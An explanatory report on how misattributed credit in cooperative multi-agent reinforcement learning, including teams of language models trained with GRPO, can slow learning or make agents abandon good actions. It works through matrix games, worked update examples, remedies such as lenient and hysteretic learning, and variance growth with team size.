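# Credit misattribution and the unlearning of good behaviour in multi-agent learning

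## What is credit misattribution, and when has a policy been unlearned?

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to do one job together. Often their only feedback is one number scoring the team's result. The credit assignment problem is to work out how much each agent, and each of its actions, contributed to that number. Credit misattribution occurs when the learning signal rates an agent or action higher or lower than its real effect on the result. Mostly this slows learning, but sometimes it makes a team that already worked get worse, because training lowers the probability of the actions that made it work.

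This is an old problem in small matrix games and robot teams, and it has returned with teams of language models. When such a team shares one final reward, training treats the agents "as if they contributed equally to the final answer" (*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, 2026), even if one agent did nearly all the work.

### The parts of a learner

This report follows *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) in using "cooperative" only for settings in which all agents share a single reward. At each step, all agents choose their actions simultaneously, each relying only on what it has observed. The environment then returns a private observation to each agent and one reward to the team.

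An agent's policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in each situation $s$. If the agent sees only part of the environment, $s$ stands for its own history of observations and actions. The return $G$ is the total reward from some step to the end of the episode, sometimes with a discount on later rewards. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the average return after taking $a$ in $s$ and then following the current policy, and a critic is a learned estimate of such averages. A baseline $b$ is a reference value, often the critic's estimate for that situation, that the training rule subtracts from the return to get the advantage.

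A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ after each sampled action:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(G - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make $a$ more probable. A positive advantage raises the probability of the sampled action, and a negative one lowers it, regardless of why the return was low.

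Subtracting a baseline $b$ changes the individual updates but not their average, provided $b$ does not depend on the agent's own action, because $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\, b = b\,\nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, extend this result to baselines that depend on the outputs of teammates working in parallel. They call a signal gradient-correct when its average update equals the true gradient of the team's expected reward. Shared reward, which gives every agent the same team score, is gradient-correct.

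Language-model training often uses a variant that has no critic, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, sets out the method. It samples a group of $n$ outputs for the same prompt, scores them $r_1, \dots, r_n$, and gives output $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}$$

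The full objective also limits how much a single update can gain by moving the policy, and it penalises drift from a reference model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that every token in an output gets the same advantage.

The better a policy already works, the harder GRPO pushes against each of its rare failures, regardless of who caused them. Dividing by the standard deviation strengthens this effect. If seven of eight outputs succeed (score 1) and one fails (score 0), the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so each success gets +0.38 and the failure gets −2.65. In an evenly split group, each success would get +1 and each failure −1.

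### Which agent, and which step

Credit can be misassigned across agents or across time. When several agents learn as a team, one team reward has to be divided among them. The simplest solution, which Panait and Luke call global reward in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, is to make every agent's reward rise and fall together. Even a single agent may take many steps before any reward arrives, and the training rule has to spread that reward back over them. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes a language-model agent that makes one wrong tool call at turn 3 and then receives the same penalty for dozens of correct later actions.

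Most real teams have both problems at once. Three agents taking ten turns each make thirty decisions but get only one number at the end for all of them. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes the signal each decision gets here as "fragile and low-SNR", meaning that it contains little signal relative to noise.

Ben-Gal and Tong prove that the distribution of rewards alone does not identify each agent's contribution. Suppose, for example, that two agents each flip a fair coin. In one system the team scores 1 when the first agent's coin lands heads, and in another when the second agent's does. Both systems produce half ones and half zeros, but the first agent affects the score only in the first system. Data that pair each reward with the actions that led to it can identify contribution, so almost every repair begins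 by recording or varying what the individual agents did.

### Agent A acts well and the team scores zero

A two-agent team is enough to show how a good action loses probability. The team scores 1 if both agents act well and 0 otherwise. Agent A acts well 80% of the time and agent B 30%, so the average score is 0.24, and that average serves as the baseline. A's policy has one parameter $\theta$, with the probability of acting well equal to $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. For this policy the gradient term is 0.2 when A acts well and −0.8 when it acts badly. With a step size of 1, the four possible rounds look like this:

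| Round | Probability | Score | Advantage | Change in A's parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good, B good | 0.24 | 1 | +0.76 | +0.152 |
| A good, B bad | 0.56 | 0 | −0.24 | −0.048 |
| A bad, B good | 0.06 | 0 | −0.24 | +0.192 |
| A bad, B bad | 0.14 | 0 | −0.24 | +0.192 |

In the most common round, A does its job, B fails, and the probability of A's good action falls from 0.800 to 0.792. With a step ten times as large, one such round lowers it to 0.71.

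The rule is still correct on average, because the changes weighted by their probabilities sum to +0.048, which is exactly the true gradient. Over many rounds at this point in training, A's good action therefore gains.

The baseline turns B's failure into a penalty for A. Without it, a failed round would change nothing and a successful one would add 0.2, so the average change would still be 0.048. In this toy team the baseline makes the updates noisier (a mean squared change of 0.0142, against 0.0096 without it), although baselines are meant to reduce noise. Ben-Gal and Tong's variance formula explains why. The best baseline weights each reward by how strongly the sampled action moves the parameters, which here gives 0.06, well below the average score of 0.24.

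In GRPO, the advantages in a group sum to zero. Suppose that in the earlier group of eight, A's part was sound every time and B spoiled one attempt. If A had written identical text in all eight, the updates to that text would cancel. But a language model rarely writes the same answer word for word eight times, so the wording that happened to accompany B's failure gets the advantage of −2.65, and the other seven wordings get positive advantages.

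### Noise, bias and aliasing

A's learning signal is noisy, meaning that it is right on average but wrong on many samples. In 70% of the rounds in which A acts well, the update makes the good action less likely. Under shared reward, each agent's update carries "every other agent's luck", as Ben-Gal and Tong put it. More samples per update, smaller steps or a better baseline would help, because the errors cancel out over time if the policy isn't unlearned first.

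A learning signal is biased when it is wrong on average, and more data then only makes the wrong answer more precise. Ben-Gal and Tong give the example of a router, a component that receives answers from several agents and passes one on. Suppose it picks agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 and agent 2's with probability 0.2, and only the chosen agent earns the reward, a rule known as winner-take-all. When both answers are correct, removing agent 1 would not reduce the team's reward, because the router would pass on agent 2's correct answer instead. Agent 1 still earns 0.8 on average. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that the bias equals the reward an agent takes from its competitors, so winner-take-all trains agents to get picked.

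A credit rule can have low noise and still be biased. In Ben-Gal and Tong's measurements on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, winner-take-all's mean squared update was about 0.6 times that of shared reward. How much the bias matters in practice is less certain. In all eight small systems where they could compute gradients exactly, winner-take-all finished below shared reward. With real language models, they could not distinguish the bias from zero, and in theory there is no bias if the router ignores the content of the answers.

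Aliasing differs from the other cases because the average itself can be accurate, but one agent's action stands for many joint actions. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) surveys agents that cannot see what their teammates do and so store values for their own actions only. Seven agents with six actions each need 42 values per state in total, instead of $6^7 = 279{,}936$. But each stored value is an average over everything the teammates did, weighted by how often they did it. In the example above, the value of A's good action is $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0 = 0.3$. If B improves until it acts well 90% of the time, the same action is worth 0.9.

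Each number correctly gives what A's good action earns with B behaving as it currently does. The mistake is to take 0.3 as the action's worth to a competent team. Neither more samples nor a gradient-correct signal will fix that, because the true gradient also depends on B's current behaviour. Where a failed attempt at coordination loses points, the good action's average can even fall below that of a poorer action, an effect known as action shadowing. Aliasing could be called a bias relative to the best joint policy, and the distinction between aliasing and bias depends partly on what one compares against. The terms are still worth keeping separate, because a better estimate of the gradient removes bias in the ordinary sense but not aliasing.

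### A test for unlearning

A single downward push, like the one on A, is not unlearning. The word needs a level that the policy had already reached. Let $J(\theta_t)$ be performance on a fixed test after $t$ updates. Training has unlearned the policy if, for some earlier point $t_0$ in the same run,

$$J(\theta_t) < J(\theta_{t_0}) - \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a margin wide enough to exclude measurement error. The other version of the test tracks the probability of an action known to be good, and asks whether $\pi(a^* \mid s)$ has fallen below its earlier value.

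Both versions can give false positives. If the earlier level is the best of fifty noisy evaluations, almost any run will seem to have declined, so the peak should be measured again. The action version can give a false positive when a task has several equally good solutions. For example, two agents that must match each other's choice can switch from both choosing left to both choosing right. The probability of "left" then collapses, although the team does as well as before.

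An agent's performance can fall because its teammates changed or because its own policy got worse. Panait and Luke observe that agents modify their behaviour as they learn, and that this "can ruin other agents' learned behaviors" by making the assumptions behind them obsolete. An agent's policy may therefore stop working even though it hasn't changed. Or the agent may adapt to a teammate's temporary exploration and discard a good policy, which Matignon and colleagues call the "destruction" of an optimal policy. An agent that sees only its own actions and the score cannot tell a changed teammate from an exploring one, or either from chance. An experimenter can separate the two cases by freezing the teammates as they were at $t_0$ and testing the later policy beside them.

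Published thresholds are usually cruder than this. Ben-Gal and Tong count an agent as collapsed if its test accuracy ends more than five percentage points below that of the untrained agent. On GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, the sampling error for an agent that solves about half of them is about 1.4 points, so chance alone would rarely produce such a drop. But the threshold is strict. An agent that gained ten points during training and then lost them all has plainly unlearned something, yet it would not count as collapsed.

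Three other things resemble unlearning. A team may never find the good policy at all, for instance by settling early on a safe and mediocre routine. Its final score can match that of a team that unlearned, and only the training curve tells them apart. In catastrophic forgetting, training on a new task overwrites what a network learned on an old one, whereas here the task and the reward stay the same throughout. (In a team this distinction blurs a little, since a changed teammate amounts to a changed task.)

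In machine unlearning, engineers deliberately remove the influence of certain data or behaviour from a trained model on request, while trying to preserve its performance. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply this to teams in *When Cooperation Must Change*. One habit they target is a robot yielding or blocking at a narrow passage while another goes through. Across five benchmarks, their method cut the average rate at which teams completed the unwanted habits by 91.4%, with a median loss of 5.9% in task performance. Unlearning caused by misattributed credit differs because it removes behaviour that nobody chose to remove, and performance falls as a result.

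"Catastrophic unlearning" describes the severe cases but is not an established term. Papers usually write of degeneration, divergence or collapse, and they use different criteria for these terms. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), a study of language-model agents trained with GRPO, reports a 26-point loss under a random-noise reward and classifies it as "severe drag" because the run never entered a state from which it could not recover. Ben-Gal and Tong's threshold for collapse is a fall of six points below the untrained agent.

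## How can teammates' mistakes make an agent abandon a good action?

When agent A acted well and agent B failed, the team only scored zero. In other tasks, a teammate's failure can leave the team worse off than if neither agent had acted. If only one of two robots lifts its end of a table, for example, the table tips over. An agent that keeps a value for each of its own actions counts this loss against "lift", even though lifting was the right action, and it stops lifting after enough such losses.

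Fulda and Ventura, in *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, study this effect, action shadowing, in agents that use Q-learning. After every try, a Q-learner moves the stored value of its action a fraction $\alpha$ (the learning rate) of the way towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. For agent $i$ and its own action $a_i$, the result is the aliased average described earlier, taken over joint actions (combinations of what all the agents do at one step):

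$$Q_i(s_i,a_i)=\sum_{\mathbf{a}} p(\mathbf{a}\mid a_i)\,Q_i(s_i,\mathbf{a})$$

Here $\mathbf{a}$ is a joint action, $Q_i(s_i,\mathbf{a})$ is its value to the agent, and $p(\mathbf{a}\mid a_i)$ is how often it occurs when the agent picks $a_i$. That frequency also depends on the random actions teammates try while exploring, which every learner needs to do.

In Fulda and Ventura's definition, an individual action shadows a joint action $\mathbf{a}^\dagger$ if the action is the agent's best choice given how its teammates behave, but every joint action containing it is worth less than $\mathbf{a}^\dagger$. An agent that chooses the action because it looks best rules out $\mathbf{a}^\dagger$, whatever its teammates do. The shadowing is maximal when $\mathbf{a}^\dagger$ is the best joint action.

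They prove that a team of Q-learners plays optimally if three conditions hold:

- Each agent has learned its best response to the others.
- No agent's best response shadows the best joint action.
- There is only one best joint action.

Without shadowing, each agent's choice belongs to some best joint action. If there is only one best joint action, all the choices must belong to it. These conditions guarantee coordination, but many teams coordinate without meeting them.

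### Never finding the best joint action

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied the problem in games small enough to work by hand. In their penalty game, two agents choose among actions a, b and c at the same moment and receive the same payoff. With the penalty set at −100, the payoffs are:

| | Partner plays a | Partner plays b | Partner plays c |
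|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays a** | 10 | 0 | −100 |
| **Agent plays b** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent plays c** | −100 | 0 | 10 |

Early in training, both agents choose more or less at random, so action a averages (10 + 0 − 100)/3 = −30. Action c also averages −30, while b averages 0.67. Both agents therefore drift to b, where they earn 2 instead of 10. Neither can then gain by switching alone, so both choosing b is a Nash equilibrium.

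Claus and Boutilier varied the penalty from 0 to −100, with 100 trials per setting. The harsher the penalty, the less often the agents ended up earning 10, and at −100 Claus and Boutilier regard convergence on b as practically certain. The learners could see each other's actions and stored a separate value for every cell of the table, including the cells worth 10. But to choose an action, they weighted the cells by how often the partner had played each action, so they were again valuing each action by the same average. A joint critic also takes every agent's actions as input, and it too has to weight the cells somehow.

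A difference reward would not help either. It subtracts what the team would have earned if the agent had taken a default action. That amount is the same whatever the agent does, so the agent's actions keep the same ranking.

The second game, the climbing game, has a single best joint action, worth 11:

| | Column agent plays a | Column agent plays b | Column agent plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row agent plays a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
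| **Row agent plays b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Row agent plays c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Under random play, action a averages −6.33 for both agents, while c averages 1.67 for the row agent and 3.67 for the column agent. In the runs that Claus and Boutilier plot over 2,500 interactions, both agents began with c, earning 5. The row agent then found that b earns 6 against a partner playing c, and switched. The column agent followed, because b now earned it 7 instead of 6, and both stayed with b. A lone move from b to a would have lowered the payoff by 37 points, and nothing in either agent's experience suggested that moving together would raise it by 4.

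These agents unlearned nothing. Their score rose at every stage, and they never had the policy worth 11.

Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, use a narrower term for this outcome, relative overgeneralization. It occurs when agents settle on a worse equilibrium because its actions do better with arbitrary partners. This can happen even when no reward is negative. In one of their examples, the agents each receive 10 if both choose *a* and 0 if only one does. The reward is 5 if both choose *b*, 7 if both choose *c*, and 6 if one chooses *b* and the other *c*. With a partner who chooses at random, *a* averages 3.33 and *c* averages 4.33, so agents drift to *c*.

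Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013), in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, picture the payoffs as a landscape with a narrow high peak and a broad lower one. An agent that averages over its partner's actions sees mostly the low ground around the narrow peak, so it ends up on the broad one. Game theorists call this outcome the risk-dominant equilibrium, which is roughly the better bet for a player unsure of what the other will do. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, lists as a known failure of independent learning that, with noise, it selects this equilibrium over the payoff-dominant one.

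Abandoning a good action may not always be a mistake. Panait and colleagues note that relative overgeneralization can shift the search from optimality to robustness, and that some problems call for robustness. If a partner will always be erratic, b is the right action in the penalty game. But most of the erratic behaviour comes from training itself and goes away later.

### Leaving it after finding it

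Suppose training has already worked, and both agents in the penalty game play a. The partner deviates with probability $e$, split equally between b and c. The agent's two candidate actions are then worth:

$$Q(a) = 10(1-e) + 0\cdot\tfrac{e}{2} - 100\cdot\tfrac{e}{2} = 10 - 60e$$

$$Q(b) = 0\cdot(1-e) + 2\cdot\tfrac{e}{2} + 0\cdot\tfrac{e}{2} = e$$

They are equal at $e = 10/61$, about 0.164. If a partner does the right thing only 83% of the time, even an agent that estimates its averages perfectly will give up an action that was earning 10.

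The same calculation for the other games shows how much results differ between beginners and established teams. Random play has a deviation rate of 0.67.

| Game | Good action's average under random play | Rival's average under random play | Deviation rate at which the rival overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty game, penalty −100 | −30 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Penalty game, penalty −10 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
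| Climbing game, column agent | −6.33 | 3.67 | 0.35 |
| Wei and Luke's game without penalties | 3.33 | 4.33 | 0.61 |

All four payoff tables mislead agents that start at random. But in two of them, an agent whose team has found the optimum would keep its action unless its partner deviated more than 60% of the time. A table that makes the optimum hard to find also makes it easy to lose only if failures carry very large penalties.

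These thresholds apply to long-run averages, but a Q-learner's stored value also changes with each new reward. Matignon and colleagues suggest a learning rate of 0.1 when the chance that at least one agent explores is also 0.1. At that rate, a single penalty lowers the value of a from 10 to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1. Because b's value is roughly 0, one mistake by the partner is enough to make the agent prefer b.

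The outcome now depends on whether the agent happens to try a again before its partner switches to b. If it does, the 10 it receives lifts the stored value to 0.1, and the pair recovers. Until then the partner earns 0 for playing a against b, so its own value for a shrinks by a tenth each round, while its occasional tries of b now earn 2. If the partner switches first, both play b, and each gives the other good reason to continue. With a learning rate of 0.05, the first penalty would have left a at 4.5, and the agent would have kept playing it. Slower learning protects against an isolated accident like this one, but not against a partner that deviates 20% of the time, because then the average reward favours b.

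Policy-gradient learners are less abrupt. In one example, two agents each play a 80% of the time, and b and c 10% each. Each action has one adjustable parameter, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that parameter. Action a is worth −2, b is worth 0.2 and c is worth −79. Yet the average update raises a's parameter most (by 5.98 times the step size, against 0.97 for b), because the update scales with how often the agent plays the action. It lowers c's by 6.95. Both agents therefore eventually stop playing c, which causes the penalties, and a's value recovers. If a fixed exploration rule kept the partner deviating 20% of the time, b would eventually displace a. Fulda and Ventura similarly observe that learning from the policy an agent is actually following sometimes prevents shadowing, but probably not where the game punishes failed coordination.

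Claus and Boutilier give a reason to expect less unlearning than this arithmetic implies. They argue that the learners converge to an equilibrium with probability approaching 1 if exploration fades, every action still occurs infinitely often, and the learning rate decreases at a suitable rate. Agents generally leave an equilibrium only after many exploratory moves close together, which become less likely as exploration decays. On this account, unlearning is mainly a risk in the middle of training, when agents have found something good but still explore a lot.

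The argument also applies to bad equilibria, though, and the decay has to suit the task. Matignon and colleagues ran ordinary Q-learning on the penalty game at −100, with 1,000 trials of 3,000 rounds for each schedule. Their agents chose actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\tau}$, where a high temperature $\tau$ means near-random choice. The temperature started at 5,000 and shrank by a constant factor each round. No trial ended at the optimum with a factor of 0.9, while 61.7% did with 0.99 and 96.6% did with 0.997, but only 73.4% did with 0.998. The fastest schedule brings the temperature below 1 after about 81 rounds, leaving little time to explore. At 0.998 the temperature is still about 12 when the trial ends, so an action worth 10 is only a little more than twice as likely to be chosen as one worth 0. The 96.6% success rate also shows that the near-certain failure Claus and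 Boutilier reported at −100 depends on the settings.

Wei and Luke provide the most direct evidence of agents leaving an optimum they had reached. They used a climbing game in which every payoff is random but has the same average as before. By about step 2,000, a had the highest value for both agents. Around step 2,500 they abandoned it for c, going from an average payoff of 11 to one of 5. Wei and Luke call this "optimal policy destruction" and see exploration by one agent at a time as the only plausible cause. (Random payoffs may also have contributed, since a bad draw looks just like a partner's mistake.)

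Their remedy is to stop exploring completely once the temperature reaches a set minimum. In ten sets of 1,000 runs for each minimum, the rate of wrong final policies rose and fell closely with the rate of destruction, and a minimum of 2 kept both low. So in this game, most final failures probably came from agents leaving the optimum. The remedy sometimes fails because the two agents don't stop exploring at the same time, and a large enough penalty can still lower the good action's estimated value.

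In larger tasks it is harder to tell the two failures apart. Matignon and colleagues trained two predators to catch a prey on a 10 × 10 grid, with a reward of 10 for a capture and a penalty of 50 for colliding or attacking without support. Ordinary Q-learning made the fewest captures of four methods, and its policies never became stable, which the researchers attribute partly to exploration destroying what each predator had learned. It also incurred the fewest penalties, 2,325 in the last 1,000 trials against 3,333 for the hysteretic method described below. This is what one would expect if the agents had learned not to attempt the risky move, though the results average only five runs.

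### Ignoring bad news

If low rewards mostly reflect teammates' temporary mistakes, an agent might do better to disregard them. Distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller proposed in 2000, disregards all of them. Its update keeps the best result so far:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \max\Big(Q(s,a),\; r + \gamma \max_{u} Q(s',u)\Big)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards, and values start at the lowest possible reward. In the penalty game, the value of action a reaches 10 the first time both agents play it, and no later penalty can lower it. Each agent also keeps its current action until another has a strictly higher value, which stops the pair from combining actions from the two equally good solutions. Matignon and colleagues cite a proof that this rule finds the optimum in any cooperative game without randomness, and in their trials it succeeded every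 time in both the penalty game and the climbing game.

Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, pays some attention to bad news. With $\delta$ the difference between the new evidence and the stored value, it applies

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \begin{cases}\alpha\,\delta & \text{if } \delta \ge 0\\ \beta\,\delta & \text{if } \delta < 0\end{cases}\qquad \beta<\alpha$$

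With $\alpha = 0.1$ for increases in value and $\beta = 0.01$ for decreases, a penalty lowers *a*'s value from 10 to 8.9 instead of to −1. If the partner deviates from *a* 20% of the time, the values settle at about 8.5 for *a* and about 1.05 for *b*, whereas the true averages are −2 and 0.2. The agent therefore stays with *a*, which gives its partner time to improve.

Optimism of this kind fails when payoffs are random. In a common variant of the climbing game, the payoff when both agents play b is either 14 or 0, with equal probability. The average is still 7, but the maximum is 14, which beats the 11 they get when both play a. An agent that remembers only the best result for each action therefore chooses b indefinitely and earns on average 4 points a round less than if both played a. Hysteretic learning has a milder form of the same weakness. If both agents keep playing b, its estimate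 of b's value settles at about 12.7 with the learning rates above, which is still higher than 11. The agent should discount low payoffs caused by a partner's mistake but count those caused by the action's own randomness, and it can't distinguish the two from the payoff alone.

Lenient learning deals with this by forgiving less as training goes on. Panait and colleagues reason that early low rewards come from teammates who are still trying things out, while late ones reflect what the action is really worth. In Wei and Luke's version, each action has a temperature $T$ that starts at 50 and falls by 0.5% each time the agent chooses it. A reward at or above the stored value always counts. A lower one counts only with probability

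$$1 - e^{-1/(\theta T)}$$

where $\theta$ sets how slowly forgiveness wears off. With $\theta = 1$, the agent accepts about 2% of bad results at the start, 22% after choosing the action 500 times, and 95% after 1,000.

Panait and colleagues show how this happens when every payoff is random. Both agents first come to believe that b is worth 14, so they choose it often and its temperature falls. They then begin to count its zero payoffs, and their estimate of b falls towards 7, so they return to the other actions. Because they have rarely chosen a, its temperature is still high and they ignore most of its penalties. Their estimate of a rises until both agents settle on it. Over ten sets of 1,000 runs, 93.5% ended with both agents choosing a.

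Wei and Luke compared the methods over 10,000 runs per game, tuning each method to each game. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the best joint action in three versions of the climbing game:

| Method | Fixed payoffs | One random payoff | All payoffs random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16.6 | 18.2 | 17.6 |
| Distributed | 100 | 28.2 | 38.7 |
| Hysteretic | 100 | 74.5 | 25.6 |
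| Lenient | 99.99 | 99.3 | 90.2 |

The first column agrees well with the results of Matignon and colleagues, who report 16% for ordinary Q-learning and 100% for the distributed and hysteretic methods. Results under randomness depend more on the settings. In their tests with all payoffs random, hysteretic learners never reached the best joint action.

Lenient learning keeps a temperature for every action in every state, which becomes difficult in large problems. In *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2019) turned the climbing game into a grid world with an estimated 16 million state-action pairs. Two firefighters each fetch an explosive device, an extinguisher or a fire blanket, which correspond to a, b and c, and then have to put out a fire together. When neither could see what the other picked up and all payoffs were random, lenient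 learners whose temperatures fell slowly hadn't converged after 10,000 episodes, while a spell of failed coordination could mislead those whose temperatures fell quickly.

Palmer and colleagues' own method tries to recognise failed coordination and leave it out of the training data. For each kind of choice $u$ (here, which equipment the agent took), it tracks an interval $[r_u^{\min}, r_u^{\max}]$ of returns that successful coordination produces. The upper end is the best return so far. The lower end starts at the same value and creeps down, but only after episodes whose return comes close to the best. The agent stores an episode for training only if its return $R$ satisfies

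$$R \ge \max\big(r_u^{\min},\; \bar{R}_u - \mathrm{SD}_u\big)$$

where $\bar{R}_u$ and $\mathrm{SD}_u$ are the mean and standard deviation of recent returns for that choice. Within the stored data the agent averages as usual, so it neither fears the penalties nor mistakes a lucky draw for a typical one.

Most of the 30 runs per setting converged on the explosive device, with both fixed and random payoffs, though a couple faltered when all payoffs were random and the agents could not see each other as they chose. When Palmer and colleagues added ten wandering civilians who block the way, the value of the extinguisher often rose above that of the explosive device and the agents miscoordinated for long stretches, but they could recover. The method has two requirements that many tasks won't meet. Someone has to define in advance which choices count as distinct, and the worst result of successful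 coordination has to be better than the penalty for failure, so that the return alone can distinguish the two.

All these rules adjust optimism by hand. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, derive it from the theory of risk, in which a risk-seeking agent prefers a gamble to a sure payment of the same average. In a one-step game, their approach amounts to ranking each action by

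$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda R}\big]$$

where $R$ is the payoff, the average runs over what the teammates do, and $\lambda$ sets the appetite for risk. As $\lambda$ approaches 0 this becomes the ordinary average, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches the maximum, which is what distributed Q-learning stores. Zhang and colleagues show that the same quantity is the best average the agents could get by departing from their current policy, minus a charge for how far they depart.

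In the penalty game with a partner that deviates 20% of the time, an agent with $\lambda = 0.1$ values a at 8.2 and b at 0.2, so it keeps its good action. But too much optimism makes the agent overvalue random payoffs. At $\lambda = 0.1$, it values the gamble between 14 and 0 at 9.3, below the 11 for two a's. At $\lambda = 0.25$, it values the gamble at 11.3 and again prefers it. A moderate $\lambda$ can therefore stop a partner's mistakes from driving out a good action without making the agent prefer the gamble, at least once the agents have found the optimum, but the safe range depends on payoffs that the agents don't know beforehand.

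The experiments so far are modest. In a two-agent grid world with exactly computed values, the ordinary method concentrated on a safe but inferior location, while the risk-seeking one concentrated on the best location. In a task where two agents keep a ball centred on a table, the best risk-seeking setting scored 169.2 over ten random seeds (standard deviation 1.6), compared with 167.9 (2.0) for hysteretic learning and 167.1 (4.1) for ordinary Q-learning. The difference in means is smaller than the spread between seeds. The version each agent can run on its own also assumes the environment responds to actions without randomness.

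## Why does a shared reward slow learning as the team grows?

A large team can learn slowly even when failed coordination carries no penalty and every average is accurate. Each agent has to work out the effect of its own action from a score that also depends on its teammates' actions, and this takes more trials as the team grows.

### The average update is right

Suppose a central controller chose every agent's action and followed the policy gradient of the team's reward. Peshkin, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, a paper that dates from 2000, prove that agents learning separately would make exactly the same updates from the same data, as long as they all receive the shared reward and learn at the same time. The probability of a joint action is the product of the agents' own probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and only one term of that sum depends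 on agent $i$'s parameters:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\prod_j \pi_j(a_j\mid s_j)=\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(a_i\mid s_i)$$

An agent can therefore follow the team's gradient without knowing what its teammates did.

As in the penalty game, learning steps that are right on average can still lead to a poor policy. In one of Peshkin and colleagues' examples, an agent settles for a safe 5 points because its partner is too unpredictable for a joint attempt at 10. The partner's choice then doesn't affect the reward, so the reward gives the partner no incentive to become more predictable.

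### Everyone else's luck

The simplest team score is a sum of separate contributions, $G=\sum_j X_j$, where agent $j$'s contribution $X_j$ has mean $\mu_j$ and variance $\sigma_j^2$. Suppose that the agents act independently and none of them affects another's contribution. Write $u_i$ for the gradient term $\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(a_i\mid s_i)$, treated here as a single number, and use the average team score as the baseline. Agent $i$'s update (leaving out the step size) then splits into two parts:

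$$(G-b)\,u_i=(X_i-\mu_i)\,u_i+\Big(\sum_{j\neq i}(X_j-\mu_j)\Big)u_i$$

The first part is the update the agent would make if it saw only its own contribution. The second is its teammates' luck, which averages zero and is unrelated to what the agent did. It leaves the average update unchanged but adds to the variance:

$$\operatorname{Var}\big[(G-b)\,u_i\big]=\operatorname{Var}\big[(X_i-\mu_i)\,u_i\big]+\mathbb{E}[u_i^2]\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma_j^2$$

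If all the contributions have the same variance $\sigma^2$, the last sum is $(n-1)\sigma^2$ for a team of $n$. The noise in each agent's update grows in proportion to the number of teammates, while the signal stays the same size.

Suppose each agent acts well half the time, contributing 1 with a good action and 0 with a bad one. With the one-parameter policy used earlier, $u_i$ is 0.5 after a good action and −0.5 after a bad one. The agent's contribution also differs from its average by 0.5 in the same direction, so its own part of the update is 0.25 in every trial. An agent rewarded only for its own contribution would therefore never make a wrong update. The teammates' part has a standard deviation of $0.25\sqrt{n-1}$.

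| Team size | Trials in which an agent that acted well sees a below-average team score | Noise as a multiple of the signal | Trials to average the noise down to the size of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 1.4 | 2 |
| 11 | 38% | 3.2 | 10 |
| 101 | 46% | 10 | 100 |

In the team of 101, the shared reward pushes an agent that acts well the wrong way almost as often as the right way. The right pushes are just frequent enough for the agent to learn eventually. The step size largely determines whether this much noise can also ruin a policy that already works.

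Rescaling the score doesn't help. Dividing it by $n$ shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which keeps updates about the same size in any team, but an agent's own action still explains less of each update as the team grows. With 101 agents, one good action adds 1 point to a score whose standard deviation is 5.

Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, extend the result to rewards that do not simply add up. They compare an agent that learns from the value of the whole joint action with one that learns from the value of its own action alone, averaged over its teammates. The first agent's updates have more variance, by at most

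$$(n-1)\,\frac{(\epsilon B_i)^2}{1-\gamma^2}$$

Here $B_i$ is the largest size of agent $i$'s gradient term, $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards, and $\epsilon$ is the largest advantage that any single agent's action can have, given what the others do. The proof adds the agents one at a time. The joint advantage is the sum of what each new agent's action changes, given the actions of those already added. The variance of the joint advantage is at most the sum of the variances of the agents' individual advantages. This is an upper bound, so the excess can grow in proportion to the team's size but doesn't have to. In the team of coin-flippers, the excess equals the bound, $(n-1)/16$.

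The comparison assumes that both agents know these values exactly. In practice, an agent must estimate the value of its own action from the same noisy scores, so the estimate contains some of that noise.

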